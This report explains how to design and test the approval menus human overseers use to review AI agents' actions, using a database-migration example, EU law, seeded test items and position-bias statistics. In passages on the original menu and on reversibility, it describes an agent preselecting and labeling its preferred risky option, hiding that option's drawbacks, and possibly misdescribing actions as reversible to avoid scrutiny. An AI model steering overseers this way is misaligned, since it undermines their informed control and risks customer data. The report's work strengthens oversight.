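An overseer should be able to stop the agent with one key, change the proposed action, or ask for other options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that offer only "allow" or "deny" and others that let users attach comments or changes to an approval.

In the agenda-setter model, the agent loses its advantage completely if the overseer can freely amend its proposals. But in surveys, people rarely use an "Other" box and often fail to notice what a list leaves out. A "Show other options" choice may work better because the overseer doesn't have to think of the missing action. If the same agent writes the new options, though, they may have the same gaps. A company could instead draw them from a list that its engineers wrote after earlier failures.

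Extra choices take time to read. For questions with one right answer, a strict list can work better, as it did in the photograph experiment.

Stopping the agent shouldn't require an explanation, because people object less when objecting takes extra work.

### One decision at a time

Approving a whole plan at once is fast, but a risky step can go unnoticed among the harmless ones. Surveys suggest that people consider items more carefully when they judge them one at a time, although separating the decisions had little effect by itself in the study of students' research proposals.

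Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tried a more thorough version. Their coding assistant, Aporia, asks yes/no questions about a feature before it writes any code. Each question comes with reasons for both answers and links to relevant code. The programmer can edit or add to the list of answers, and Aporia writes tests to check that the code follows them.

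Fourteen programmers added features to a system for reviewing conference papers. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, using the same underlying model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules they had put in place, such as who could see a paper's reviews. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted what the code did, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer said of a session with Claude Code, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia but didn't report a significantly higher workload.

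The study shows that people better understood what they had approved, but not that they made better choices. It also can't separate the effects of the questions, the list and the tests, although the programmers valued the list most and rarely read the tests closely. The questions didn't always make people think, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

Aporia asks yes/no questions, which conflicts with the survey advice to name the competing answers. Kasibatla and colleagues chose this format because people in early trials found writing an answer to every question too demanding. An approval screen can name both answers without requiring a written reply by asking "Keep the checks on or switch them off?", which takes no more effort to answer than a yes/no question.

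The main objection to splitting up plans is that the extra requests can tire people. Some programmers in the study said they would use Aporia when they were unsure what they wanted or the task was critical, but preferred an ordinary agent for small edits. Three programmers also had trouble changing direction partway through. Even when a plan is split up, the agent still chooses which questions to ask.

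For the eleven-step migration plan, the company could let overseers approve the harmless steps together and ask them separately about step six, which switches off the checks. The menu should still show the combined result of the batch, because several steps that look harmless can add up to something the user prohibited, as in the invoice example.

### Written reasons

For serious actions, the overseer should write a sentence explaining the approval. In one study, students who had to give reasons rejected many more of an AI's flawed suggestions than those who didn't. Based on the median times, giving each reason took roughly 20 extra seconds.

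Other questions may not have the same effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the result, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and others did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed results, but the difference was significant only against the group that considered changes, not against the group with no questions. The assumptions group also gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions, after adjusting for people's characteristics.

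Overseers can also start writing reasons by rote, so the company should require them only for a few serious decisions and ask for something specific, such as what will happen to the faulty records.

If overseers must type a sentence to approve an action but can stop it with one key, the menu biases them toward stopping. That is usually the safer bias when the action is irreversible. When stopping is also harmful, approving and stopping should take equal effort.

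### What European law says

In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The case concerned Planet49, whose online lottery page made visitors untick a box to refuse tracking. The court reasoned that a user who left the box ticked might not have read the accompanying information or even noticed the box.

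That ruling covers consent to cookies and data processing, not an employee's approval of an agent's action. But a company reading its approval logs has the same problem, because it can't tell whether an overseer who kept a preselected option agreed with it or didn't notice it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to ignore or reverse such a system's output and stop the system safely. Its makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The article has no rules on how to order or label options, and it wouldn't normally cover an agent that only moves a database.

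The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

### Stakes and reversibility

The right format for an approval menu depends on the request. A company can choose one by asking how much harm the action could do and how easily someone could undo it.

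| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | Act without asking and keep a record | Show a preview and approve as a batch |
| A lot at stake | Show a menu with a labeled recommendation | Ask for the overseer's view first, then a separate decision and a written reason |

Renaming a temporary file belongs in the top left, and permanently deleting a folder of old drafts belongs in the top right. Moving a website to a new version is a serious step, but it belongs in the bottom left if an engineer can switch back within a minute.

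An action can become harder to undo over time. At 3 a.m., the company can still undo a retry with the checks off by restoring the backup. By noon, customers may have placed hundreds of orders in the new database, and restoring the backup would erase them. When nobody is sure how long an action will remain reversible, the company should treat it as hard to undo. The company should also judge reversibility itself, since an agent could avoid scrutiny by calling its preferred action reversible.

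### The migration menu, before and after

The original migration menu might look like this, with the first option already selected:

1. Retry with checks off (Recommended). Finishes by 3 a.m.
2. Patch the data and continue. May take longer.
3. Roll back. Loses tonight's work.
4. Pause and call an engineer. May cause delays.

The agent goes ahead with the first option after 60 seconds. The menu mentions a drawback for every action except the one the agent prefers.

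A redesigned version would have two screens. The first would list facts from the system's own records: the migration stopped after moving 20% of the customer records, 200 old records break the new rules, this evening's backup works, and customers need the database at 8 a.m. Below the list would be the question "What should happen now?" The overseer could write a few words or choose "I can't tell from this information", which would call an engineer.

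The second screen lists the actions, with the easiest to undo first and nothing selected:

| Key | Action | What it does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Pause and call an engineer | Leaves the database half moved until the engineer logs in | Resume the job |
| R | Roll back | Restores this evening's database and discards tonight's work | Run the migration again |
| P | Patch the data and continue | Lets the agent edit 200 customer records | Restore the original values from the backup |
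| C | Retry with checks off | Lets 200 faulty records into the new database and finishes by 3 a.m. | Restore the backup, but only before customers start using the new database |

The agent's recommendation appears below the table, along with its reason and anything the agent hasn't checked. The agent recorded this recommendation before the overseer answered the first question. The overseer must give a written reason for choosing P or C, because either could damage customer data. The overseer can also propose another action or open a list of options that the company's engineers wrote. If nobody answers by 2:30 a.m., the job stays paused and the system calls the engineer.

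This would take the overseer perhaps two minutes instead of two seconds. That is reasonable for a rare failure involving customer records but too long for each of 50 requests a day. The new menu also has its own biases. Putting "pause and call an engineer" first will probably wake engineers more often, sometimes for no good reason. Overseers who have written down a poor idea may stick with it even after seeing a better one. Nobody has tested these rules together, so the company should compare the new menu with the old one before relying on it.

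## How can a team measure format bias in its own system?

A team can measure the effect of position by shuffling the options and counting how often overseers choose each position. To measure the effects of labels, defaults and wording, it needs to compare two versions of the screen separately for each. Neither method shows whether overseers decided well, so the team also needs some requests whose right answers it already knows.

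### Shuffle the options and keep a log

The application should shuffle each menu after the agent has written the options, so that the agent can't influence the order. A label such as "(Recommended)" should move with its option. Someone should also check that the options make sense in any order, because an agent may write an option like "same as above, but in smaller batches".

The log needs one row per menu:

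| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact wording and place of every option | "Chose 2" means nothing without them |
| Any label, preselection and starting place of the cursor | These can push people toward an option too |
| The choice, including refusals and typed answers | People who leave the list also tell the team something |
| Whether the overseer answered or the time ran out | A timeout is not a choice |
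| Seconds between display and answer | Very fast answers suggest that nobody read the menu |
| A code for the overseer | One person's habit can look like everyone's |

A full shuffle sometimes puts the riskiest action at the top. *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) describes a less disruptive method from search engines, which swaps only neighboring items. The company could randomly swap "roll back" with "patch the data and continue" and always leave "retry with checks off" last. If overseers choose the same option more often when it is one place higher, the increase is the effect of moving it up one place.

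### Why each place should get an equal share

Suppose overseers choose purely by content, and 70% of them would choose to roll back wherever that option appeared. A random order puts "roll back" first in a quarter of the menus, so it adds 0.70 × 1/4 to the first place's share. The other options add a quarter of their own popularity. With k options, where q₁ to qₖ are the shares of overseers who prefer each one, the total is:

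P(choice is in first place) = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) × 1/k = 1/k

The shares add up to 1, so each place gets 1/k of the choices, where k is the number of options, however unequal the options are. The team therefore doesn't need to know which options are good, and can combine menus about different problems as long as they have the same number of options. It should leave typed answers and timeouts out of this calculation.

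Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, applied the same logic to 1,082 Americans who ranked four parts of their identity, such as religion and political party. Four items have 24 possible rankings, so when the items appear on the screen in random order, each pattern should occur 4.2% of the time. Instead, 8.8% of people ranked the items in exactly the order shown, and 6.7% in the reverse order.

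Shuffling spreads such careless answers evenly over the options, which makes popular options look less popular than they are and unpopular ones look more popular.

### A worked example

Suppose the company collects 1,200 menus with four options each, and overseers choose the first place 408 times, or 34%. Without a position effect, the expected number is 300, or 25%. The standard error, which measures how much the share would vary by chance, is:

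√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,200) = 0.0125

The gap of 9 percentage points is 7.2 times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

To turn the gap into an estimate, suppose that a share s of choices goes to the top option regardless of what it is, and the rest follow content. A quarter of the choices that follow content also land on the top option, so:

s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.75s = 0.34

This gives s = 0.12, or 144 of the 1,200 choices. About 36 of those would have gone to the same option anyway, so position changed about 108 choices.

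The model assumes that position has no influence on the other 88% of choices. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested a similar idea by altering the rankings of a major search engine. A model in which some users click the top result indiscriminately fit the data poorly. For the top few results, the best model had people reading from the top and stopping at the first worthwhile result, much like the earlier model of an overseer reading a menu.

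Both models can produce 408 choices in first place, but they predict different numbers further down:

| Place | Some choices always go to the top | Overseers stop at the first acceptable option |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 408 | 408 |
| 2nd | 264 | 322 |
| 3rd | 264 | 258 |
| 4th | 264 | 212 |

The last column assumes that each option has about a 27% chance of seeming acceptable. If the company's counts look like that column, the extra choices at the top are still real, but they come from people who read part of the menu, so the 12% doesn't represent blind choices.

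The estimate of s also treats the 1,200 choices as independent, which is doubtful when one person answers many menus. If a single employee answered 144 of them and always picked the top option, while everyone else ignored position, the company would see the same 34%. That would still be strong evidence of a position effect in these menus, because the application drew each order separately, but it would provide almost no information about the other employees. The company should calculate the share for each overseer and base its margin of error on how much those shares vary.

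### Testing labels, defaults and wording

A team needs a split-ballot experiment to measure the effect of a label such as "(Recommended)". The application randomly shows or hides the label, and the team compares how often overseers choose the recommended option in each version. Counting how often they choose each position isn't enough, because the agent labels the option it prefers, and overseers might choose that option without the label. The team can test preselection the same way, or compare "Retry with checks off?" with "Keep the checks on or switch them off?"

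Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rule for how many requests such a test needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of requests per version, p is the average approval rate across the two versions, and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points around an approval rate of 50%, the team needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 requests per version.

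The 16 comes from two conventions. A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and a test is usually designed to detect a real difference 80% of the time. To meet both, the real difference has to be about 2.84 standard errors. Setting the difference equal to 2.84 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives a factor of about 16. Even with 1,600 requests per version, one test in five would miss a real 5-point difference.

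Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many requests. When approval rates are around 50%, a team needs 400 requests per version to detect a 10-point difference and 10,000 to detect a 2-point difference. A company with one failed migration a night would have about 180 requests per version after a year, enough to detect only a difference of about 15 points. It would learn more by showing many overseers the same past failures.

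Lehr's rule also assumes independent answers. In *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give an example in which each person sees only one version. The usual formula gave 1,440 sessions per version, but allowing for the similarity between one person's sessions raised that to 3,986. Beck and colleagues expected a milder problem in their study of AI suggestions and planned for a 25% larger sample.

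If the team randomly picks a version for each request instead of each person, every overseer sees both versions, which avoids much of this problem. But an overseer who sees a label on Monday and none on Tuesday may conclude that the agent is less sure on Tuesday.

A team can also test two changes at once. Smyth and colleagues did this in their satisfaction surveys by combining two orders of the answers with two orders of "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" in the question. A company could test four versions, with or without a label and with or without preselection, and use the same 3,200 requests to measure the effect of each change. Finding out whether preselection matters more when there is also a label would take about four times as many requests, if that extra effect were the same size.

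The team should set the sample size and the main comparison before it starts. If it checks the results every day and stops at the first significant one, it will often report effects that don't exist.

### Seeded test items

A seeded test item is a request with a known right answer, placed among real ones to see whether overseers catch it. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were seeded items. A company's application should disconnect the approve button from the agent for these items, so that approving one does no harm. It should also tell the overseer that the item was a test right after they answer, before they wake an engineer about it.

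*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends starting from a verified example and making one known change. The company could take an old request to delete a test copy of the database, which its engineers agreed was safe, and change the target to the live customer records. The unchanged request serves as the matching safe item. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests also planting requests whose scope is ambiguous, but these are useful only if experts have agreed on the right answer beforehand.

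Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analyzed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport. Screeners who caught more of the projected items were also more likely to catch real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. But they caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so the scores overestimated how well they detected real items.

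One reason may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images, and about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In one, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. An overseer could similarly recognize a test command if it names a server the company doesn't have.

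The airports' rate of 1% to 4% is a reasonable starting point for approval requests, though nobody seems to have tested it there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. A test in which half the requests are dangerous will therefore make overseers look more alert than they normally are. Regular seeding may also make them more alert in their real work, which is one reason airports do it, but that benefit could fade if the seeding stops.

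Scoring an individual overseer reliably takes many test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. If a score has consequences for the employee, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 items on average. If an overseer answers 50 requests a day and 2% of them are seeded test items, they see one test item a day and would need about five months to reach 100. Ten such overseers would together reach 100 in two weeks, so seeded items are much better for comparing screens than for ranking employees.

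As with an automated check, the company must count refusals of safe requests as well as missed dangers. The airport's system kept no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the best screeners were better at spotting threats or just flagged more often. Anthropic's published results for its testers also lack a usable record of false alarms.

Overseers may see only what an automated check passes on to them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at leading AI companies review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have checked it first. In such a setup, a team should add some test items before the automated check to measure how many get past both the check and the people, since items added after it test only the people.

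### Different choices or worse ones?

A position effect changes which option overseers choose, but this does no harm if all the options are equally good. To measure the harm, the company needs menus in which the best option is known and the order is shuffled.

In the earlier example, 12% of choices go to the top option regardless. If the other choices are right 80% of the time, overseers pick the best option 82.4% of the time when it is first and 70.4% when it is anywhere else. Across all positions, they are right 73.4% of the time, so the habit lowers their accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. But if the agent always listed the best option first, these overseers would score higher than people who ignored position, so a team can detect the habit only when the best option is somewhere else.

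For yes/no requests, a company can separate the two problems with a standard measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of dangerous requests rejected) − z(share of safe requests rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means that overseers are better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. These results are invented:

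| Screen | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| "Approve" preselected | 60% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Details hidden | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |

When "approve" is preselected, overseers can tell dangerous requests from safe ones about as well as before, but they need stronger grounds to reject a request. When the details are hidden, they become worse at telling the two apart. Overseers approve twice as many dangerous requests with either screen as with the neutral one, so preselection can do serious damage even if it doesn't make them less discerning. Removing the preselection should fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires giving overseers better information.

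*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a shift of this kind in AI reviewers. When the reviewers also saw a record of how the work was done, they still caught the errors but rejected more of the correct work.

*Known Good, Known Bad* compares a neutral request for review with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If overseers catch many more dangerous commands after the instruction, they probably knew enough to spot them but weren't looking, so more training in databases wouldn't help them much.

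### What reviewers should be told

Overseers should know that the company mixes test requests in with real ones, roughly how often it does so, what it records and who sees the results. They shouldn't know which requests are tests. Airport screeners work under similar conditions and learn immediately whether an item they flagged was a test image. Announcing the tests may improve the results by making people more careful. Secret tests are riskier, because an employee who discovers one may dismiss the next real emergency as another test.

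Anthropic told its testers that it was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating them on. Leaving that out is easier to justify with people hired for a study than with employees, who can't easily refuse and may fear for their jobs. An employer that withholds the exact purpose should at least explain it afterwards.

Missing one item is also weak evidence of carelessness. Atsusaka and Kim gave people two attention checks in the same survey, and the results had a correlation of only 0.25, so failing one only weakly predicted failing the other. A company that disciplines overseers for a single miss will mostly punish bad luck, and will teach them to reject anything unusual.

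Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image. So if an overseer flags a suspicious command and the system replies "this was not a test," it should add that the command still needs checking.

### When live testing is wrong

Testing two screens on real decisions is defensible if the team doesn't know which is better and would be willing to use either. It is wrong to put "(Recommended)" on "retry with checks off" at random, or to hide the warning about faulty records, just to see how many employees approve that option, because the customers whose records are at risk never agreed to the experiment.

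Even shuffling the options can be too risky, because a hurried overseer is more likely to approve the retry when the menu is shuffled than when the retry is always listed last. For actions that are serious and hard to undo, the company should replay past failures on a copy of the database. It also shouldn't send a fake emergency to someone who is handling a real one.

Any live test needs someone who isn't invested in the new design to watch for harm and stop the test if one version is clearly worse.

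Overseers in a replay know that nothing will break, so they may take less care than usual, or more because somebody is watching. The company can check for this by running the same comparison in a replay and on real requests with little at stake, such as choosing file names. If a label shifts choices by 10 points in both, its effect in a replayed emergency is more believable, although the pressure of a real emergency could still change the effect.
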